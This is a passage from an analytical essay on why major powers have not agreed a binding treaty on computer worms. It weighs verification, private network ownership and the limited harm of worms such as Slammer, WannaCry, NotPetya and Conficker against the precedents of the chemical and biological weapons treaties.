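The trade-off can be milder when inspectors can check compliance without learning other secrets. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect missile production after the Americans found a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Nobody has an equivalent for unknown code, because a scanner can search for a worm it already has on file but not for one its makers have kept secret. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that nobody could penetrate the inspector's office, as the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. An office holding several countries' exploits would be a very attractive target, and even the NSA failed to keep EternalBlue from leaking.

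### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why inspections are tolerable for some technologies and not for others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so that alone cannot be the answer. They look at how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The first determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second how much they will see that is none of their business. Applied to 24 technologies, this gives four groups:

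| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. Inspecting a government's computer network would reveal much more about them, so states have more reason to refuse it.

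This explains the lack of limits on possessing cyber weapons better than the general point that computers have civilian uses. But it overlaps with the state-interest explanation. Vaynman and Volpe count a technology as widely used partly because armed forces rely on it for many missions, and armed forces would also be reluctant to give up such a technology. A treaty in the dead zone could fail because inspections reveal too much, because the tools are too valuable, or both. The dead zone doesn't rule out every treaty, since the Biological Weapons Convention falls inside it and exists despite serious verification problems.

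### Banning the release instead of the worm

Many specialists have given up on controlling the tools and would ban certain acts instead. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) interviewed experts about the obstacles, which included verification, attribution, rapid technical change and the role of private firms. The experts saw no chance for verification because it would be too intrusive, according to ESMT Berlin's press release about the study, *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024). Pleil concludes that states should agree on which actions to forbid and use attribution to hold offenders responsible. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest managing behaviour where limits on capabilities cannot work.

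This also makes definitions less of a problem. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) note in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* that some definitions of a cyber weapon depend on its target, its purpose and the damage intended, which nobody can assess until somebody uses the weapon. Such a definition would work for a ban on using weapons in certain ways, but not for a ban on building them.

Supporters of a treaty also argue that it would not have to restrict possession of cyber weapons. Cold War treaties concentrated on possession because a single use of a nuclear weapon would have done irreparable damage, and because it would soon have been clear who had launched a missile. Cyberattacks are usually less destructive and harder to trace, so a treaty could focus on identifying who was responsible after an attack.

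The argument is especially strong for worms, because a worm becomes easier to notice as it spreads. Suppose that each infected computer has one chance in 10,000 of leading somebody to notice the worm. The chance that anyone notices is then about 1 percent with 100 infected machines, 63 percent with 10,000, and more than 99.9 percent with 100,000. Real infections are not independent of one another, and a worm can avoid machines with security software, as fast16 did. But wider spread still makes detection more likely, which helps a treaty because the worms that do the most harm to bystanders are generally the easiest to detect. WannaCry, for example, was discovered without inspections.

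A ban on release would therefore need no inspections if it covered only worms that spread beyond their target. It would be much weaker against a worm that stays inside one laboratory, because that worm might remain secret for twenty years. States could also keep their stockpiles and release them whenever they decided the treaty no longer suited them. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under this approach a state can respond only after the damage is done.

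People would notice a spreading worm but might not know who wrote it, so enforcement would depend on attribution, and the accused government would have new excuses. It could say that somebody stole the worm, which would be believable given the history of EternalBlue, or that a test went wrong. A treaty could deal with the first excuse by making states responsible for securing what they build, and with the second by forbidding accidental releases too. Both rules would make it riskier for a state to keep a stockpile, without requiring inspections.

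The difficulty of verification was therefore a convincing reason to refuse the ban on developing and producing information weapons that Russia raised in September 1998, but it is a poor reason to refuse a binding version of the norm on critical infrastructure, because that norm forbids an act and lets states keep their tools. States would disagree over who decides that a government has broken the rule. Russia wants to forbid unfounded accusations, but the PIR Center's summary of Russia's latest draft convention mentions no joint body to judge which accusations are well founded. The United States publishes more evidence about foreign hackers than almost anyone, but it does not want a binding rule that such evidence could be used to enforce.

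## Did private ownership of networks stand in the way?

One explanation for why the major powers stayed out of a treaty is that they could not have kept it, because private companies own most of the networks that worms travel through. Companies also write the software that worms exploit, find many of the flaws in it and do much of the repair work after an outbreak. A government can promise not to fire its own missiles, but it does not control the millions of computers that belong to other people.

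The explanation is most convincing for a country's promise that no attack will come from its territory. Each computer that WannaCry infected attacked others, so a computer in an Ohio office that lacked the security update could have infected one in Japan. To prevent this, Washington would have had to make companies install updates promptly and make internet providers check customers' traffic for infections. Goldsmith's warning that a treaty would require intrusive regulation of private networks applies well here. Companies would have paid for much of the work, so they had a reason to lobby against such rules.

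### How much private companies own

The private sector is usually said to own 85 percent of critical infrastructure in the United States. The figure goes back at least to July 2002, when the government's first *National Strategy for Homeland Security* said the private sector owned "85 percent of our infrastructure" without giving a source. Rosenzweig (2021), in *Is It Really 85 Percent?*, looked for data behind the figure and found none. Official reports had been citing one another, and a presidential commission that studied the subject in detail in 1997 had not used the figure. Limnéll, in *Countering Hybrid Threats*, gives a range of 80 to 90 percent for many Western countries.

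Three students at George Washington University later examined ownership in water, food and non-nuclear energy. In *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, Rosenzweig (2022) reports their finding that private owners have 77 percent of Florida's utilities, but public utilities serve 92 percent of the population. These appear to be water utilities, since the security commentator Dale Peterson takes the same 92 percent from the study's water data. He lists public shares of 95 percent in Texas and 82 percent in California, but only 38 percent in Delaware. The private share therefore depends on the sector and on whether one counts companies or customers.

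The 85 percent figure is a guess that people have repeated for more than twenty years, but the explanation does not depend on it. Private firms clearly run most American telecommunications, and nearly all the worms discussed so far infected Windows, which a private firm wrote.

Ownership also varies between countries. Rosenzweig notes that the Chinese state controls all of China's critical infrastructure, and China supports a treaty while the United States opposes one. Private ownership could explain that disagreement, but so could many other differences between them. Rosenzweig also thinks it plausible that the French state controls more of its infrastructure than the American government does, yet France showed little interest in a new treaty in July 2026.

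### The fight over intrusion software

The best evidence that companies can obstruct limits comes from the export controls of the Wassenaar Arrangement. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded by getting "intrusion software" added to the Wassenaar list in 2013 (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The term covers software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracts data or makes a program follow instructions from outside. A stealthy worm could easily meet this definition.

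The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, so the control did not cover a finished worm. Wolf (2016), in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, his testimony as the US official responsible for export controls, explains that anyone with an infected computer might otherwise have exported controlled code unknowingly, for instance by forwarding an email to another country. A worm makes this problem worse because it can cross a border without anyone forwarding anything. Wolf called the members' decision the first multilateral export control on offensive cyber tools.

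In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to put the controls into effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), companies would have needed a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. The department would normally have refused a licence for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. But the draft made an exception for certain exports to or on behalf of the US government. The rule would have restricted private companies while protecting the government's own supply, much as the Pentagon's lawyers had wanted foreign hacking laws to exempt American forces.

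The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them negative. Wolf's summary of them contains three main objections:

- The definition was so broad that it caught tools for removing malware and repairing software.
- Security testers need programs with the same features as an attacker's, so they would have needed licences for ordinary work.
- Researchers often have to explain exactly how a flaw can be exploited before anyone can repair it, and many of them work in other countries.

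Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware gave an example of the last problem, according to Federal News Network. A researcher in Poland worked for a Dutch parent company, VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the people writing the fix were in India. Under the draft, handling that one flaw would have required several licences, including some for conversations between American and foreign colleagues in the same office.

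The controls had critics inside the government as well as among companies. Wolf testified that his own department had feared they would harm the government's security programs as well as private ones. At the same hearing, a Homeland Security official asked for the draft to be re-examined, and a State Department official admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" (House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2016).

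The State Department official added that most other Wassenaar members had already applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". *Arms Control 2.0* (Mulbry, 2021) reports that the European Union had adopted the wording verbatim in October 2014. Europe also has many privately owned networks, so private ownership alone cannot explain the opposition in the United States. The American draft caused some of that opposition. Hinck notes that the Commerce Department had removed exemptions that would have covered many commercial products, and had provided none for security research. But security firms also objected to the underlying Wassenaar text, so a better American draft would not have satisfied all of them.

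The United States then went back to the other members. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* describes a letter of March 2016 in which the commerce secretary proposed dropping the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The other members did not agree to narrower language that year, but in December 2017 they accepted exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. A new American rule followed in October 2021. It took effect in March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022), more than eight years after the original agreement. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) sets out the new terms, which differ from the 2015 draft in these ways:

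| | Draft of May 2015 | Rule of October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Where exporters need a licence | Every country except Canada | Mainly sanctioned countries, government customers in countries such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and many private customers in China and Russia |
| Systems covered | Those designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Those designed to generate, command and control, or deliver it |
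| Sharing technology to report a flaw or respond to an attack | No exemption | Exempt |

The companies delayed and narrowed the rule but did not stop it. The rule covered their own products and research, whereas a US government promise not to release worms would not have required VMware to apply for any licences.

The Wassenaar controls are also a weak model for a treaty. They do not legally bind members, and Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that no member can veto another's exports. The group includes Russia but not China or Israel, although Israeli law adopts the controls automatically.

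### Companies that wanted limits on governments

Microsoft itself called for a treaty in February 2017, when its president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention to protect civilians from government cyberattacks in peacetime. Governments would have promised not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling or selling them. They would also have shown restraint in developing cyber weapons and kept any they built limited, precise and not reusable. An independent organisation would have investigated attacks and published evidence about who was responsible.

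NotPetya came four months later and would have violated several of these terms. Stuxnet is a harder case because its payload was precise but others could study and reuse the design.

No government took up the proposal, but Microsoft continued to promote the idea. With the company's support, Barbieri, Darnis and Polito (2018) looked for lessons in the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They presented their study, *Non-proliferation Regime for Cyber Weapons*, at an event Microsoft helped organise in Brussels.

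Microsoft stood to benefit from its own plan. It could repair Windows sooner if governments had to report flaws, and the treaty obligations would fall on governments, while companies would make a separate voluntary pledge. This self-interest counts against the private-ownership explanation, because it gave one of the most important software companies a reason to support limits on states. Firms that sold hacking tools to governments, such as Italy's Hacking Team, had the opposite interest, but they were much smaller.

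Many more companies supported the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a voluntary declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France launched in November 2018. Its supporters agree to work together on several aims, including preventing malicious activity that causes significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm to people and critical infrastructure. A badly controlled worm can cause harm of this kind. More than 50 states joined at the start, along with well over 100 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Facebook.

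The United States, Russia and China did not join the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace when it was launched in 2018. The United States joined in November 2021, under a new president, but Russia and China did not. American networks were no less private in 2021 than in 2018, so something other than private ownership must have changed the US position. Joining committed the United States to little because the declaration is not binding, and it did not lead the United States to accept a treaty.

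### How the chemical weapons treaty reaches private factories

Private companies also own much of the chemical industry, and many of their products can be turned into weapons. States still agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It must then pass laws that forbid people and companies under its authority from doing any of this. It must also collect information from industry and let international inspectors visit certain factories.

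Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can also be made into mustard gas. A plant that makes more than one tonne a year has to declare its production to its government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Above ten tonnes, the plant is also open to routine inspection. The company's duties come from national law, since it does not itself sign the Chemical Weapons Convention.

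The main American chemical trade association helped negotiators work out the procedures for these inspections and campaigned for the United States to ratify the convention, though chemical companies could have fought the inspections as an intrusion. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so the association had a commercial reason to support ratification.

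Inspecting software would be much harder, but this is a problem of verification rather than private ownership, because it would be just as hard if the government owned every computer in the country.

### Duties on owners and promises by governments

A treaty duty to keep networks clean would still be complicated, because the government would have to decide which companies it covered, tell them what to do and check that they did it. This can be a lot of work. The European Union's 2016 directive on network security required member states to identify the operators of essential services and supervise their security. Pawlak and Géry (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, report that most identified fewer than 500, but Finland identified almost 11,000, many of them in health care. Even so, the EU made these duties binding and later adopted a second directive.

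Private ownership of networks was probably not the main obstacle. If it had been, states should have found duties on private operators harder to accept than promises about their own agencies. But Pawlak and Géry, who propose a treaty on critical infrastructure, think governments may resist binding prohibitions on attacks and that duties to improve security and cooperate would be more promising. Existing law similarly regulates private operators and punishes private hackers, but has no specific peacetime rule against governments' own worms.

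A promise not to release worms would apply to a government's own officers and anyone it hired. Russia, for example, could have forbidden its officers to release NotPetya through the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc without owning the program. A treaty would have to cover contractors because a government could otherwise pay a company to release the worm. International law already treats acts that a private group carries out on a state's instructions as the state's own, so negotiators would not need a new rule for this.

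## Were worms too mild, and too quickly repaired, to force a treaty?

Governments seldom spend years negotiating over a problem that does little harm or that somebody else has already fixed, and worms may have looked like both. Nobody has firmly traced a death to a worm, and engineers often had networks running again before diplomats could have met. Either fact would lower H, the harm a state expects from other parties' code, in the inequality p × H > V + T, so the state would give up less to avoid that harm.

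### How much damage worms did

Slammer spread in January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from contacting the networks the researchers were watching. Slammer had no payload, but its traffic overloaded networks. Data-entry terminals failed at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and airlines cancelled flights. The paper gives no figure for the cost.

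WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide and hit England's National Health Service (NHS) particularly hard. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that it locked staff at 34 trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, out of their computers. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, often because they had switched systems off as a precaution. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, but nobody counted the diverted ambulances. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and, using the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments, estimated that the total was more than 19,000.

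The most careful evidence of how a worm affects people comes from Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. They used daily hospital records from April to June 2017 to test whether activity changed more at infected trusts than at uninfected ones during the week of the attack. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between hospitals, such as size, and they also adjusted for weekdays and public holidays.

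Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, with emergency admissions down 4 percent and planned ones down 9 percent. They also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. Ghafur and colleagues found no significant drop in activity across England as a whole. They valued the lost care at £5.9 million and calculated that it would have been about £35 million if the worm had infected every trust. The health department's estimate was about £92 million, most of it for restoring data and systems. The department based the lost-care part of that estimate on an assumption that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of NHS services. Ghafur and colleagues measured the change in activity, but only in hospitals, so they missed the 595 family doctors' practices that the worm also infected.

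Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in emergency department deaths. They estimated the difference between infected and uninfected trusts at zero deaths per trust per day, with a margin of 0.1 either way. Over a week and roughly 30 infected trusts, that margin leaves room for about 20 extra deaths. The data also left out anyone who died on a ward or at home. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm to patients, and at least 139 people with suspected cancer had urgent appointments cancelled.

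*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, another study of English hospitals, does link the attack to deaths. Hospitals that WannaCry affected had a mortality index about 7 points higher for 2017. If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, as is common, the worm could explain that gap only by causing as many extra deaths as these hospitals normally see in nearly four weeks. That is hard to believe of a disruption that lasted about a week. Hospitals with neglected computers may well have had other problems that raised their death rates.

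The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is 10 billion dollars. CyOTE (2025), a US government program on the security of industrial systems, repeats it and reports at least 65 affected countries. The estimate comes from a White House assessment that a former official confirmed to *Wired*, and it is uncertain. The Irregular Warfare Initiative added up the losses that companies had published and reached 4.9 billion dollars. That total is close to the full damage only if companies that published nothing lost little, and it probably misses much of the damage in Ukraine, where CyOTE places 75 percent of the reported infections. Even the published losses are uncertain, since figures for the delivery company FedEx range from 400 million to 1 billion dollars.

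The total could also be too low, because a company can lose money when its supplier's computers fail. In *Pirates without Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found that the losses spread to customers of the firms NotPetya hit and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. In the first version of the study, they estimated the customers' losses at 15 billion dollars (Roland 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*).

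These sums are large for a company but modest for a government. If an attack costing 10 billion dollars came once a decade, H would be about 1 billion a year for all the affected countries together. In the earlier example, where V + T was 5, a state with an H of 1 would refuse even a treaty that worked perfectly. But H is the harm officials expect, and they may fear much worse than any worm has done so far.

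### The Pentagon's prediction of 1999

In the espionage chapter of their 1999 paper, the Department of Defense lawyers used spying as a guide to how the world would treat attacks on computers, and they expected other countries to react weakly. A country that catches a foreign spy may imprison the spy, but the state that sent the spy usually suffers nothing worse than public complaints and the expulsion of some diplomats. The lawyers suggested that this is because losing a secret is a more abstract injury than losing lives or property, and because a government that spies is in a poor position to object when others do.

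They predicted that countries might well treat a computer attack as a use of force if it killed people and destroyed property. They thought the world was unlikely to be "much exercised" by an attack that only made an information system seem less reliable. Unless the consequences were widespread and dramatic, they expected a reaction like the one to espionage, which they called "tepid".

As predicted, neither Slammer nor Conficker led to a serious diplomatic dispute. But this is only partial evidence that low harm prevented a treaty. The lawyers' second reason for the weak reaction to spying was that the victims also spy, which is an explanation based on state interest. A government with an offensive cyber program may keep quiet about a foreign worm, even a seriously damaging one, because it wants to remain free to release its own.

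### Slammer in January 2003

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes, but the spread slowed because the copies soon competed for the same network capacity. Even so, within three minutes they were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and after ten minutes the worm had infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines.

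Network operators responded using their ordinary authority over their own equipment. Within an hour, many had set their routers to discard the worm's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

Networks recovered quickly mainly because of how the worm's author had written it. Slammer used a network port that few essential services relied on, so operators could block that port without doing much damage. Moore and colleagues think that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking the port could have done more harm than the worm. Slammer also had no payload. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have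 erased the hard drives of infected machines. Operators would not have responded to that version any faster.

### WannaCry on 12 May 2017

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who was supposed to be on holiday, stopped WannaCry. The timeline below combines his account, MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), with those of the National Audit Office and Ghafur and colleagues.

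| Time in Britain | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9:00 | WannaCry starts to spread widely |
| 13:00 | The health department learns that something is wrong |
| About 14:30 | Hutchins comes back from lunch and gets a copy of the worm; he soon registers a web address that he finds it contacting |
| 16:00 | NHS England declares a major incident |
| 18:23 | Hutchins asks a colleague to check the code; the colleague wrongly concludes that registering the address set off the encryption |
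| Soon afterwards | Another researcher, Darien Huss, reports that the registration stopped the worm, and Hutchins confirms this by testing it |
| 18:45 | NHS England activates its emergency plans and takes over coordination |

Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins suspects that its makers wanted to detect the test systems researchers use, some of which answer requests even to unregistered addresses. By registering the address, he made every new copy shut down as if it were in a test system.

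He had no official authority, but anyone can buy an unused web address, and he had registered several thousand in the previous year to track infections. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that the practice is so common that somebody was bound to register this one. It was lucky that doing so stopped the worm, because registering such an address usually lets researchers count infected machines and only sometimes lets them control the malware. The day of the week also helped, because most family doctors' practices close at weekends.

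Public agencies played a supporting role. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran the information-sharing service where Hutchins noticed the outbreak, and the FBI helped warn victims abroad. The NHS had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it locally. With email down, some staff coordinated over WhatsApp on their own phones.

The registration did not repair computers that WannaCry had already encrypted, and two hospitals were still diverting patients on 16 May. The registration also worked only against versions that used the same address. Three days after the outbreak, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported that the security firm had found a new version with a different address and registered that one. Researchers could not have used this method against a version with the address check removed.

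Chance also helped the shipping company Maersk recover from NotPetya the following month. According to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, the worm corrupted the roughly 150 servers that held the company's user accounts, and Maersk had no other backup. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline just before the attack.

### Conficker from 2008 to 2010

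Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. It built a network of infected machines that its unknown author could command. Every day, each machine generated a new list of 250 web addresses, the same on every machine, and checked them for instructions. The author needed to register only one of these addresses to send instructions, so defenders had to block all 250.

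A small firm called Support Intelligence began buying the addresses with its own money. According to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), it asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, for financial relief on 28 January 2009. A week later, researchers, ICANN officials, an FBI agent and the companies that run domain endings such as .com met in Atlanta. The companies agreed to block the addresses, and ICANN waived its fees. On 12 February the group, later known as the Conficker Working Group, announced itself, and Microsoft offered 250,000 dollars for information leading to the conviction of the worm's author.

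Conficker's author responded within weeks with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings, most of them national, such as .cn for China. ICANN had to find registries worldwide and persuade them to block the addresses. Some would not act without a court order, and a few said complying would break their country's law. China, which the group had expected to be difficult, had agreed almost at once to block the earlier addresses. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, records that volunteers missed two addresses by mistake in March. Nearly a million machines received the new version despite the group's efforts.

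On 1 April, when the new version was due to start using its longer list, nothing happened. A week later the author used direct connections between infected machines, which the volunteers could not block, to install software that tricked people into paying for fake virus protection. As far as anyone knows, that was the most harmful thing the author did with Conficker. The Rendon Group credits the volunteers with hindering the author but suspects that the author was not trying very hard, perhaps because of the publicity.

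The group had no legal authority over the internet. It relied on the registries' control of their own domain endings, on ICANN's contracts and on goodwill. Its members sometimes took down suspicious websites without a regulator's supervision, and restored the few that turned out to be legitimate. Police agencies from several countries followed the group's mailing lists, but the Rendon Group found that the US government contributed little.

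The Conficker Working Group contained the worm but did not remove it, and about seven million computers were still infected in October 2009, nearly a year after the outbreak. Conficker had infected computers of the British, French and German armed forces, and for more than a year millions of machines remained open to commands from an unknown person. If quick repair had kept governments from negotiating over earlier worms, they should have started after Conficker, when they had both a reason and the time. No government proposed a treaty on worms. Conficker did little visible damage, though, so low harm could still explain their inaction.

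### Why a costly worm brought no treaty

The limited harm from worms is a plausible reason for the first American refusal. The Pentagon's lawyers observed in 1999 that countries usually negotiate treaties only after they begin to feel a problem's consequences, and no worm had yet done damage on NotPetya's scale. The containment of Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry came after that decision, so it cannot have influenced it. Engineers had, however, contained the Morris worm in 1988, and the Pentagon's research agency funded the first incident response team within weeks.

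NotPetya is a harder case for the low-harm explanation, because it cost billions and provoked a strong reaction. When Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018, the British defence secretary spoke of "a new era of warfare", and Fortune (2018) reported vague threats of retaliation from both countries. The US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned Russian military intelligence the next month. The European Union imposed its own sanctions in July 2020, and American prosecutors charged six officers that October. These measures punished particular people and organisations but created no new rule for states. If low damage had been the main obstacle to a treaty, the costliest worm on record should have moved at least some of its victims towards one.

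Ukraine had most of the infections, yet it rejected a new legal instrument at the UN in July 2026. So did the United States and South Korea, which had the largest shares of Slammer's known victims, at 43 and 12 percent. The harm to Ukraine, H, is plainly high. But Ukraine probably expects Russia to sign a treaty and then break it, which makes p, the share of the harm a treaty would remove, close to zero.

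Defenders of the low-harm explanation can still argue that treaties result from deaths rather than financial losses. NotPetya doesn't refute this, since nobody has shown that it killed anyone. A worm that shut down ventilators in a hundred hospitals might lead to calls for a ban within weeks. Nothing like this has happened, so the claim about bodily harm remains untested for worms, while the evidence counts against the claim about economic damage.

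Low harm also explains a lack of public demand better than it explains governments' refusal. Voters who have never suffered from a worm will not campaign for a treaty, and a busy foreign ministry won't draft one unprompted. But Russia and others did propose limits, and governments had to respond. A government that thought the subject unimportant could have abstained or let the talks drift. The United States instead sponsored a rival resolution in 2018 and, in 2026, opposed any language suggesting a need for new binding rules. Indifference does not explain that much effort, but the value of the tools, the burden of inspections or distrust of Russia's texts could.

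Mild damage may still have made a treaty easier to refuse. A government that wanted to keep its worms did not have to defend them to the families of people killed by worms. On this reading, the major powers had an interest in refusing, and the low harm meant they were under no pressure to agree.

### Did technical success hide the need for rules?

A related argument is that engineers repaired the networks so quickly after each worm that officials may have concluded the problem was under control, although the next worm could be far worse. Quick repair could have had this effect even if no diplomat ever mentioned it, which makes the argument hard to test.

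If the argument is right, some official papers should cite successful repairs as a reason not to negotiate, and those papers would be the most direct evidence for it. The RAND study that an American task force used in 1998 comes close, since one of its four possible futures was a world in which attacks do modest damage and victims recover fast. Officials had therefore encountered the idea, but no public record shows that it persuaded them.

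Interest in binding rules should also have grown after the response to a worm went visibly wrong. In May 2009, for example, President Obama criticised the "disorganized response to Conficker". The Rendon Group reports that the volunteers took this as a criticism of the federal government rather than of themselves. Obama complained that federal agencies did not coordinate well with one another or with private companies, and he wanted a better response.

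Comparing countries would also help. If quick repair weakened the demand for a treaty, then among states with similar allies, those with weak incident response teams should want one more than those with strong teams. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. The one clear statement from a poorly defended country does not fit the prediction well, since Kiribati asked the UN in July 2026 for help with existing law before any new rules.

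Engineers openly acknowledged that their successes were fragile. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2003 that system administrators could not conceivably respond to a worm as fast as Slammer. Piscitello warned in 2010 that improvised cooperation might not work on a larger scale or for several emergencies at once. Officials could have read these warnings, but the proposed remedies were technical and organisational: defences that react automatically, better contact lists and a permanent response centre for the internet's naming system. Officials who took their advice from engineers would have heard a strong case for spending more on defence and very little about limiting what states release.

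One of the voluntary norms of 2015 is that states should not attack one another's incident response teams or use their own to attack others.

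## What do other weapons treaties show about these explanations?

So far no binding rule covers worms, and several of their features could explain why. Worms are useful to some states, hard to find on other people's computers, dependent on private networks and fairly mild in their effects on people. Their history alone cannot show which of these features matters, because the outcome has always been the same. Other weapons combine the features differently, and states have banned some of those weapons.

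In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present. They think success depends on whether states want a limit and whether one is feasible. In deciding whether they want one, states weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate harm and danger to political stability. Military value matters most. A limit is feasible if it clearly separates what is permitted from what is forbidden, states can comply with it and check on one another, and few countries need to agree. Private ownership is not among their factors, and past harm matters mainly because it can make a weapon seem more horrible.

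### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons are the physical weapons most like computer worms. Many germs copy themselves from one host to the next, and whoever releases them cannot call them back. The comparison is imperfect because armies also chose some germs that do not normally pass from person to person, such as the anthrax in the American arsenal.

In 1969 President Richard Nixon's administration reviewed its policy on biological and chemical weapons. National Security Council staff summarised the review for a meeting on 30 October. They described biological agents as cheap and highly toxic, but also unreliable and "relatively uncontrollable", since nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area. Almost any industrial country could make them. A country under attack might never identify the attacker, and if it did, retaliating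 with biological weapons would come too late to achieve much. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological weapons unnecessary. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

Much of this description also fits a badly controlled worm, which is cheap, hard to confine or trace, and within reach of many countries.

The staff set out four options, from keeping a full arsenal to doing only defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured doing only defensive research. This was also the only option that would let the United States support Britain's draft treaty. The staff left the treaty for a later decision and listed verification among the questions to consider then. Officials therefore judged what the weapons were worth before they settled whether anyone could verify a ban.

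Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November. In his public statement, he supported the principles of the British draft but said his government would seek to clarify it so that it included the necessary safeguards (Nixon, 1969).

Nixon treated chemical weapons differently in the same decision, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renouncing their first use but keeping them to deter other countries and to retaliate. The National Security Council staff had found a possible use for them. Nerve agents act quickly enough to be used on a battlefield, and retaliating with them would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and protective clothing too. The United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents.

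This case is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of these treaties. One government considered two weapons at the same time, both covered by old taboos against poison, and gave up the one it saw no use for. Its staff had somewhat better intelligence about foreign chemical programs than about biological ones, so if ease of checking had decided the matter, the government should have given up chemical weapons first.

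The administration considered politics as well as military value. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the administration was under pressure from public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified. One critic, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, gave Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risks and limited usefulness. The council's staff also thought that keeping a full arsenal would do unacceptable political damage. Without the critics, the program might have continued for years despite its low value. But the government kept its chemical weapons, which the critics also opposed.

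### A treaty without inspections

The Soviet Union first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its position in 1971. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. Outsiders find these activities the hardest to see, yet the convention provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

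In the inequality p × H > V + T, both V and T were close to zero for the United States, because it had already given up its weapons and no inspectors would come. Even a treaty that removed very little of the danger was therefore worth signing. So poor verification does not always prevent a binding ban on possession, although it can make the ban much less effective.

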